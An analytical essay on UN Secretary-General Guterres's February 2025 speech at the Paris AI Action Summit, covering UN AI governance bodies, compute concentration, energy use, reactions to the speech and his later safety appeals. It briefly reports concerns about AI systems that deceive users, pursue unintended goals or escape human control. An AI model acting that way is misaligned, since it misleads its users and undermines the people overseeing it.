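# António Guterres's speech at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

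## What was the Paris summit, and what had UN members already agreed?

United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres spoke for under eight minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that the power to build artificial intelligence was becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries, as the UN's *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February* records. He also urged governments to set up two UN institutions: a panel of scientists to assess research on AI for every country, and a regular meeting on how to govern the technology.

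UN members had promised both less than five months earlier, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. They had not yet decided how either would operate, and Guterres was asking them to finish that work.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended along with the European Union. Their joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and worried especially about cybersecurity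 and biotechnology. They also included a few lines about poorer countries and resolved to keep up "an inclusive global dialogue".

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and said they wanted to bridge AI divides between and within countries. The AI divide is the gap between those who have the computing power, data, skills and money to build AI and those who do not. Few countries without those resources signed the declaration; the signatories were ten countries and the EU, with no African or Latin American government among them, and neither China nor India. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by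 countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Guterres also addressed the summit and, China Daily reported, complained that AI systems were going into use "with little oversight or accountability".

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 at the Grand Palais, and called it an "action" summit where many had expected a "safety" one. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy on AI, gave two reasons in a podcast interview quoted in Hugo Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025). She thought talk of safety tends to dwell on risks and so holds people back, and after two summits the hosts wanted to show "that you're not just meeting to meet". The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

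President Emmanuel Macron chaired the summit with Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India. The choice of co-chair was a signal about who should have a say. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the hosts' three aims: to give many more users access to safe and independent AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to bring about effective and inclusive global governance. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to the summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The gathering was plainly bigger and more mixed than Bletchley, though that figure is hard to compare with Bletchley's 28 because it includes companies, researchers and campaign groups as well as governments.

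Macron also announced private pledges of nearly €110 billion for AI in France at the summit, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion investment programme. The US Vice President, JD Vance, opened his speech by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which the law firm Wiggin noted with some dismay. So Guterres's theme of unequal access suited the hosts' agenda far better than it would have suited that of the Bletchley summit. It was less clear that a call for new institutions to oversee AI would be welcome.

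The older agenda did reach Paris through the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the British government published in January 2025. In it, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarised the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might reduce them, but recommended no policies. Their subjects included the global divide in AI research and the concentration of the AI market, both close to the themes of Guterres's speech two weeks later.

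The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report. The UK, not the UN, then commissioned Bengio and housed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute, a state body for research on advanced AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UN's formal role was to nominate one member of the advisory panel, as 30 countries, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) also did. The UN chose Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology.

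The project's resemblance to a UN body was deliberate, though. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* said the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN. The UK would run the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term home, a choice to be informed by discussions that included the talks under the Global Digital Compact. In February 2025, it was unclear whether a UN panel would absorb Bengio's project, compete with it or work beside it. Bengio's group later published a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, again with the UN as one of many nominators.

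### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Guterres could ask for a UN panel on AI but had no power to create one. *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer", who also carries out other functions assigned by the main UN organs. The Secretary-General has one independent political power under the chapter and may bring a threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention, but cannot give orders to governments.

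The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can set up new UN bodies. Chapter IV of the UN Charter lets it establish the "subsidiary organs" it thinks necessary and approve the budget that would pay for them. On most questions, however, it can only make recommendations to member states. This limits which of Guterres's requests the Assembly could meet by itself. It could create a scientific panel or a yearly conference, but it could not enact an AI law in the United States or China, or make a company in California transfer computing power to a university in Kenya.

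A Secretary-General can only convene, propose and talk. Kofi Annan (2006), who held the post from 1997 to 2006, wrote that it combines two conflicting roles. A mediator often has to keep quiet in public, while a Secretary-General on the "bully pulpit" speaks for universal values and for humanity as a whole. Annan thought that being impartial in this second role does not mean being neutral. Guterres was in the second role in Paris. Speaking out is risky because the Secretary-General depends on the criticized states for money and cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?* quotes the UN expert Stephen Schlesinger, who doubts that any Secretary-General can succeed after alienating the United States. The US has historically been the UN's largest funder, and it is home to many of the leading AI companies.

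### The Advisory Body and its count of absent countries

A Secretary-General can, however, appoint advisers. On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN chose from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind any government or employer.

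Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), is the source of the figure that people cite most often for the exclusion of poorer countries. The members took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which states had joined each:

- the AI principles of the OECD and those of the G20 (both 2019)
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
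- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none of the 29 in the Western group.

The first of those numbers means little, because the seven countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement. No other country could have been party to all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on the sample. The Advisory Body left out regional agreements, the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and two General Assembly resolutions, where the absent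 countries were more likely to have taken part. Several of the forums it did include have a fixed membership. It is fair to conclude that most countries were not represented in the forums where richer countries were writing their AI principles. But a count of signatures can't show whether being represented would have given them much influence.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. The first was an international scientific panel, modelled on the IPCC, whose unpaid experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, shorter quarterly digests, and special reports when new dangers appeared. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. States could also use the dialogue to share information voluntarily about serious AI incidents. The others included an exchange for technical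 standards, a common framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate this work.

Two more recommendations concerned capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, infrastructure and computing power they need to build, use and oversee AI. The Advisory Body proposed a network of training centres and a global fund. As evidence of the need, it said it could find no developing country that hosted any of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models. In a footnote, it acknowledged that these clusters are only a rough proxy, because most lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The members thought it "unrealistic" to promise everyone computing power that even rich countries struggle to get, and hoped instead to "put a floor under the AI divide".

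The members were just as cautious about giving the UN authority, and none of the seven proposals would let it inspect a laboratory or punish a company. They cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions, but acknowledged that harder functions such as verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more acute.

### What the Global Digital Compact promised

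The Advisory Body announced its report on 19 September 2024, in *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later the General Assembly adopted the Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, but the dates suggest a looser connection. Diplomats had been discussing the Compact since at least the spring, so a report released this late can hardly have shaped much of the text. More likely, the two processes ran side by side, and the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 and its many briefings of governments carried ideas from one to the other.

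The fifth and last objective of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Under it, members decided to establish a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel" on AI and to "initiate a Global Dialogue on AI Governance". The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) later repeated this wording. Both bodies would deal only with civilian AI, since the Compact does not cover military uses.

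On capacity-building, members committed to helping provide developing countries with the means to carry out the Compact, including money, training and "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The commitment doesn't specify how much money or who will pay, and "mutually agreed" lets any holder of technology refuse. Members also agreed, as one of the Compact's principles, that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". Guterres repeated this concern in Paris when he complained about power in the hands of a few.

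The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank, reports criticism that the Compact grew vaguer with each revision as diplomats looked for wording that everyone could accept. This is partly true of the AI passages. UN members clearly committed to having a panel and a dialogue, but they still had to negotiate how many scientists would sit on the panel, who would choose them, what they could investigate and where the money would come from.

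That round had barely begun when Guterres spoke on 11 February. According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, member states held a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025 and a second on 19 February, and outside organisations had until 21 February to send in their views. The first full draft came on 19 March, more than a month after the speech. Four revisions followed, and the Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact*, an explainer on the agreement, described countries as still trying to work out how much authority the panel would have.

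## What did Guterres argue, and does the argument hold?

Guterres opened by asking whether the world was ready for the future, and answered that it was not and might not even be ready for the present. He said AI had gone from science fiction to a force that was changing work and daily life. In his view, it brought gains for education, health and farming but also tested shared values and rights.

He also said the power of AI sat "in the hands of a few". Some companies and countries were moving ahead with record investments while most developing nations were "out in the cold". He thought this could deepen divisions between states and wanted governments to prevent a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" by using the technology to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

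Guterres gave the opening of the speech in French, so its best-known lines are translations. In the bilingual text, *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, the power lies with "une poignée de personnes", a handful of people. The English "a few" could mean people, companies or countries, and the UN summary of the trip has "a few companies". The wording affects how to check the claim, because companies and countries need separate evidence.

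Guterres switched to English to call the UN an inclusive and effective platform for "AI solidarity". He described the Global Digital Compact as the first universal agreement on governing AI. He said the Scientific Panel would pool expertise from around the world and give every country the same understanding of AI's risks and benefits, and he urged everyone to support it "without delay". The Global Dialogue, he said, would give all countries a voice and help to protect human rights, prevent misuse and make national rules compatible across borders.

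Guterres was careful to say that the UN would complement existing efforts, and he listed the OECD's AI principles, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and four regional organisations. He did not mention that his own High-Level Advisory Body had found that most countries did not belong to several of these forums, perhaps because he needed the member countries' votes and money.

Guterres asked for digital infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale" and for training, so that people in poorer countries could be "active participants" in AI and not only users. He called the Advisory Body's proposed capacity-building network "an economic necessity and a moral imperative". He also promised a report on voluntary ways to fund such work and welcomed the launch of Current AI.

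Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, launched in Paris that day with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies such as Google and Salesforce. It plans to widen access to data, support open-source tools and develop ways to audit AI systems, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025).

The UN's all-English version of the speech calls it by a different name, the "AI Foundation for Public Interest". The same name appears in Guterres's *Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development* (2025), released on the day of the speech. Both names almost certainly refer to the same body. The day before, Kahn (2025) had reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that a new foundation "called Current AI"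 was coming, so the English text may preserve a phrase from an earlier draft.

Guterres's last subject was energy. He said AI could help with climate action, but energy-intensive systems were already putting an "unsustainable strain" on the planet. He closed by asking who decides which problems AI should solve, who benefits most, and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. He argued that everyone must have a part in answering these questions because they affect everyone. Political philosophers call this the all-affected principle. The principle is attractive, but it doesn't specify how much say each person should have, or whether a government's seat at the UN is enough to provide it.

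### What he asked for, and of whom

| Request | Whom he addressed |
|---|---|
| Support the creation of the Scientific Panel without delay | "Everyone", though only UN member states could vote on it |
| Use the Global Dialogue to align rules on AI | UN member states |
| Build a global capacity-building network | Nobody by name |
| Commit to global guardrails, share best practices, and shape fair policy and business models | Governments and technology leaders |
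| Provide early funding for capacity-building | Development banks and philanthropies |
| Design AI that uses less energy, and run it on sustainable power | Nobody by name |
| Help others find their way through a complex subject | Academics and "thought leaders" |

The General Assembly could create the panel and the dialogue itself. For his other requests, Guterres set no deadline, named no sum of money and did not say what he meant by a guardrail.

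### Is AI power in the hands of a few?

For computing power, the answer is clearly yes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles data on about 500 AI supercomputers up to early 2025, around the time of the speech. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, while the UK, Germany and Japan had only marginal shares. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, although the researchers think the distribution is broadly representative. They also point out that people can rent many of these machines from abroad, so a computer's users may be in a different country.

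Newer figures are similar. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China. The small drop from 75% doesn't show that the gap is closing, because Epoch worked from customs records and Pilz and colleagues from a list of machines.

Ownership by companies is about as lopsided, and became more so after the speech. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. That figure is too low because it omits chips smuggled into China despite US export controls, which Epoch's median estimate puts at roughly a third of China's total. But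 even double the Chinese share would be far below the share of the five American companies.

The leaders' shares don't show how many countries have nothing. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a worldwide census of AI chips in public clouds that matches Guterres's "haves" and "have-nots" more closely. The census sorts countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

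Private investment in AI is even more concentrated. US companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in the UK, according to Stanford University's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The survey's growth rates imply about $110 billion for the US and $9.4 billion for China in 2024, the last full year before the speech. On these figures, the American share of the world total rose from about 73% to 83% in one year. No African or Latin American country was in the top 15 in 2025, though India was, with slightly more than Germany. These numbers understate China's spending because they omit state-backed funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Including those funds would raise China's total but not the totals of the countries Guterres was worried about.

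Talent is less concentrated. Another chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the US in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The US has about 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed. The list omits China and all African countries, so it can't show how far behind the poorest countries are. China has many researchers, since it leads the world in AI publications and received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024. The US and China produced 80 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified in 2025.

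### Do free models close the gap?

The best objection to this picture is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, three weeks before the speech. Anyone could download and run it without paying for a licence. The Next Web (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model that February, and that Chinese and American models have traded the lead several times since. A university that could never afford to train such a model can adapt one to a local language or to the needs of a local hospital. Developers have kept releasing models this way, and in 2025 unrestricted download was the second most common form of release for notable models, after access through the developer's own servers, according to Stanford HAI.

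Making AI and using it widely don't always go together. The US makes the most notable models but ranks 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. But Singapore and the Emirates are both rich, and Stanford HAI finds that use rises strongly with income per person. Even a free model needs chips and electricity to run, and a country in the Compute Desert has to rent the chips.

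DeepSeek's success is even weaker evidence about who can build AI, because the company is based in the country with the second-largest stock of computing power. DeepSeek showed that a rival with fewer chips could catch up with the leader, but not that a country with far less computing power, such as Kenya, could do the same.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that poorer countries could host the machines instead, noting that South Africa already houses data centres for Amazon and Microsoft and that many countries in the global south have cheap land. It took 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre able to train the most capable models. By March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware, so a 10-megawatt site was no longer close to the frontier.

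Hosting a machine also gives a country less control than owning it. In 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon promised over $35 billion there by 2030 for AI and logistics. India will get jobs, and perhaps better service, from these projects, but Microsoft and Amazon, both based in Washington state, will still decide what the computers do.

Guterres was right about building AI, and the evidence has grown stronger since he spoke. His "have-nots" are harder to identify in the use of AI, because downloadable models have made a real difference to who can use it.

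### Was the Compact the "first universal agreement"?

Two earlier texts have a good claim to that title. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which sets out principles and the actions governments should take to apply them in areas such as data, education and health. The absence of the US, which left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined only in 2023, is a serious gap in a "universal" agreement on AI.

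General Assembly resolution 78/265 has no such gap. The US led the drafting, more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024, six months before the Compact. It encourages countries to develop rules and safeguards for AI and to help developing countries gain access to the technology. Like the Compact, it covers only civilian AI and is not binding.

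Resolution 78/265 contradicts Guterres's claim that the Compact was the first universal agreement on AI governance, on any ordinary meaning of "governance". It would have been accurate to call the Compact the first universal agreement to set up institutions for governing AI, because it contains a decision to create a scientific panel and a dialogue, while UNESCO's text is about ethics and the resolution is mostly encouragement. Little else in the speech depends on the claim, since a scientific panel would be just as useful if the Compact had been the third such agreement.

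### Is AI's energy use "unsustainable"?

The best figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Working backwards from the growth rates gives roughly 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5%, for 2024, the year before Guterres spoke. AI's share was smaller, because data centres also handle email, video and other online services.

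Those numbers are small for a strain on the whole planet, but they are growing quickly. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, and demand from AI-focused centres rose even faster. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world total.

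The strain is also very uneven. Data centres accounted for around half of the increase in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. A grid operator near a cluster of new data centres can have a serious problem even while data centres' share of global electricity use is under 2%.

So "already unsustainable" overstates the case for the planet as a whole. Guterres could more safely have said that demand was growing too fast for some local grids, and that the effect on the climate would depend on where the extra power came from. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, put the point more carefully at the same summit. UN Geneva's *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution* quotes him as saying that governments faced the challenge of finding clean, sustainable and affordable electricity.

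Guterres wanted algorithms and infrastructure that use less energy. According to the IEA, the energy needed for each AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, but AI's total energy use is still rising because more people use AI and give it more demanding tasks. Guterres's other demand, that AI run on sustainable energy, would do more for the climate.

### Does a voice bring a share of the power?

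The argument is weakest where it moves from the problem to the solution. Guterres objected that a few companies and countries hold most of the AI capability, but his main remedy was a better forum for discussing it. Joining the Global Dialogue does not give a government chips or require Amazon to answer its questions.

A voice would still help small countries, which could use the dialogue to influence technical standards before richer ones settle them. A health ministry with no AI specialists could use the panel's reports to judge a salesman's claims. But influence over AI often comes from controlling the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that mainly a few governments in the global north were trying to use computing power as a policy tool. Countries without chips still have customers, and a large group of them could jointly set conditions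 for selling AI in their markets, but Guterres did not propose this.

Guterres did propose capacity-building, which answers part of the objection. The proposal is most convincing on skills, because training people costs far less than building data centres, and India already has more leading AI authors and inventors than Germany. But India also had the largest net outflow of these people in 2025 among the countries in the Stanford HAI data, so training helps a country less if it has no computing power or well-paid work to keep people there.

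The funding sources he suggested for computing power were far too small for the "unprecedented scale" he wanted. He looked to voluntary finance, development banks and philanthropy. Current AI's $400 million, which he called an important contribution, is about 6% of the hardware cost of Colossus alone, and most of its plans concern data, open tools and auditing. Current AI had only just started spending in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion if current trends continue.

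The Advisory Body's more modest aim of ensuring a minimum level of AI capacity in every country is easier to defend. Donors could plausibly pay for enough shared computing power to let researchers in poor countries adapt and run free models. Those countries would then be active participants in a limited but useful sense, though they would still depend on foreign companies for the models and the chips.

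Capacity-building would also give them little influence over those companies. Guterres asked technology leaders to commit to guardrails and fair business models, and the only reason he gave was that it was in everyone's interest.

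## How was the appeal received, and did it say too little about safety?

Governments agreed to Guterres's main request on the day he made it, but they had settled the wording before he spoke. The summit closed with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or Paris Statement. In the fourth paragraph, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and promised to align existing efforts on AI governance without duplicating them.

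### A promise drafted before the speech

EU governments had to approve the text before the European Commission could endorse it, so EU records show when it was drafted. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Commission presented drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted the final version on 4 February, a week before the speech. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member governments had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy from the next day, already contains the sentence about the panel and the dialogue, word for word.

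The drafters changed that paragraph after 7 February. In that day's copy, the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, while in the final text they only take note of discussions in other forums. The sentence on the two UN bodies was already in the earlier copy and stayed the same, so the speech can't have caused it, though UN officials may have lobbied for it in January. The sentence adds nothing to the Global Digital Compact, since it includes no date or funding.

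Published counts of the signatories differ because the French president's office issued two lists. The first has 73 numbered entries but includes Estonia twice, which leaves 57 countries and 15 organisations, such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. It also includes the UN, so Guterres's own organisation had endorsed the promise he was urging governments to keep. The second list, in the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), adds Cambodia and drops every organisation except the EU and the African Union Commission. Its totals of 58 countries and 60 signatories are the best figures to use.

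Fifty-seven of the 58 signatories are UN members (the Vatican is not), or just under 30% of the General Assembly. Seven are African and four are Latin American, a clear improvement on the Seoul Declaration, which had none from either region. But 47 of Africa's 54 states are still missing from a statement about inclusion. The lists don't show whether those governments refused to sign or never had the chance.

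### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and Britain did not sign the summit declaration, and neither explained why at first, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A British spokesperson then told the Financial Times that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security, as quoted in *France’s AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

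Britain's complaint about clarity was fair. The Paris Statement leaves open how the panel would work, which Guterres wanted governments to settle, so the British objection, taken at face value, was close to his own appeal. But it may not have been Britain's only reason for not signing. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that the day before the speech, after American objections had become public, the science minister Peter Kyle was still saying that Britain "was in negotiations". Britain may not have wanted to sign without the United States, but that is a guess.

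The American reasons for not backing the statement are known here only second-hand, from a CSIS report that US officials disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. JD Vance's speech was more about regulation than about the statement. He said a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary", as quoted in Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact*. He gave European examples, complaining that the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship and that the EU's data protection law made the European market too complicated for small firms.

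Vance's argument has some force against those laws, because compliance costs burden a small company more than Google. It has very little force against a panel that assesses research and prescribes nothing, or against a yearly meeting of up to two days. The reported dislike of multilateralism was a much bigger threat to what Guterres wanted, and it lasted. In February 2026 the US voted against appointing the panel's members. Vance also said that the US meant to keep its leading position in AI, which is the kind of concentration Guterres had just described as a danger.

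India and China were far closer to Guterres's position. Narendra Modi called for countries to "democratise technology" and give everyone access, especially in the Global South. He also wanted standards that "address risks, and build trust", according to the Indian diplomat Sibi George's summary in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (2025). China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share what they achieved in AI. All three men wanted the benefits of AI to spread, and India and China accepted a role for the UN when they signed the Paris Statement. China could accept that role easily because neither new UN body could make it share its computing power.

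The speech attracted little notice. The CSIS analysis discusses what Macron, Vance and Ursula von der Leyen said and does not mention Guterres. But some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for an end to these summits so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments such as the Compact and the panel, a change that would have been welcome to Guterres. India still hosted another summit a year later.

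### The complaint that Paris neglected the dangers

Many people who worry about advanced AI left Paris unhappy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement. He thought AI would be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He worried about people using it to build biological or nuclear weapons, and about systems that deceive their users or pursue goals nobody intended. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans, and to help measure these dangers with outside evaluators.

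The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, went further and urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. CSIS reports that the institute found it extremely vague and unambitious. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes organisations hastily arranging presentations on security threats in hotels around the city, while the summit confined discussion of Yoshua Bengio's safety report to a back room.

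The Paris Statement largely supports the critics' view. Its fifth paragraph, on "Trust and Safety", praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits but mentions only one risk, to the integrity of information. At Bletchley, 15 months earlier, many of the same governments had warned of catastrophic harm.

Other observers approved of the change. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a "rhetoric" of AI safety that dwelt on existential threats, but they also thought the summit had missed an opportunity. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a digital trade partnership, called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate.

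All of these were judgments on the summit. Amodei's statement does not mention Guterres, and the two men disagreed about how widely AI capacity should be spread, a more basic question than safety. Amodei wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI and give much more attention to governing the supply of chips, while Guterres wanted AI infrastructure in many more countries, some of which are not democracies.

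### What Guterres said about danger, in Paris and elsewhere

The objection fits the speech, however. In Paris, Guterres mentioned risks, misuse and "global guardrails", but he never used the word "safety" or asked for tests of powerful models, limits on their development or a ban on autonomous weapons.

Guterres knew about these dangers, because he had listed them at Bletchley Park. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, Guterres (2023) complained that developers had released powerful models "with little consideration for the safety and security of users". He warned that terrorists might use them, that people could lose control of them, and that someone could combine AI with biotechnology to cause harm. He also discussed inequality, which he called "not a risk" but "a reality", and pointed out that one ranking of countries' preparedness for AI had no African country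 in its top 50. That speech was not much longer than the one in Paris, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission.

By the second half of 2026, he was talking about safety constantly:

| Speech | Main worry | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023 | Developers were releasing powerful models faster than anyone could govern them | Global oversight, with the UN as the place to coordinate it |
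| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | AI was outrunning institutions, and a handful of companies and countries controlled it | Common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to check its risks |
| Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown, 23 November 2026 | Risks were growing fast and many countries could not manage them | A multilateral framework for managing AI risks, within a year |
| Security Council, 24 November 2026 | AI in warfare, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race | The same baselines and framework, plus a binding agreement on autonomous weapons |

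In Geneva, Guterres made safety the first of his four priorities (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He proposed a pledge that no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. He also called for international law to ban "killer robots", while admitting that the dialogue covered only civilian AI. The Paris Statement was also limited to civilian AI, and Guterres could have gone beyond that limit there just as easily.

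Guterres made his most detailed proposal at the Bridgetown summit, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), his proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage all this alone. He also wanted openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

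Reports differ on how much Guterres expected and how soon. The UN's own account, which allAfrica carried, says he called on governments to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and the AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), both report that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. The two requests are compatible if talks start at once. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

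He also said in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would require slowing development whenever safety research fell behind, a much stronger demand than any he made in Paris. The reports don't mention how it would be enforced.

The next day he raised both the common baselines and the risk framework at the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons, and said the decision to use them must rest with humans alone.

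Several things had changed since Paris. Guterres pointed to recent cyberattacks and outages, and to AI developers raising the alarm about their own systems. At the General Assembly's annual gathering in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The Scientific Panel had also been set up, and in June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports.

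That warning is the best defence of the Paris speech. Guterres asked for a body that could warn every government about the dangers with more authority than he had, and 16 months later that body did so. But Bengio's group had already published its evidence less than two weeks before he spoke, and he could have cited it and asked governments to agree on how to test the most powerful models. Perhaps he thought that hosts who were tired of safety, and an American delegation hostile to new rules, would listen more readily to a speech about development, but it did not win over the Americans.

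### Do inclusion and safety compete?

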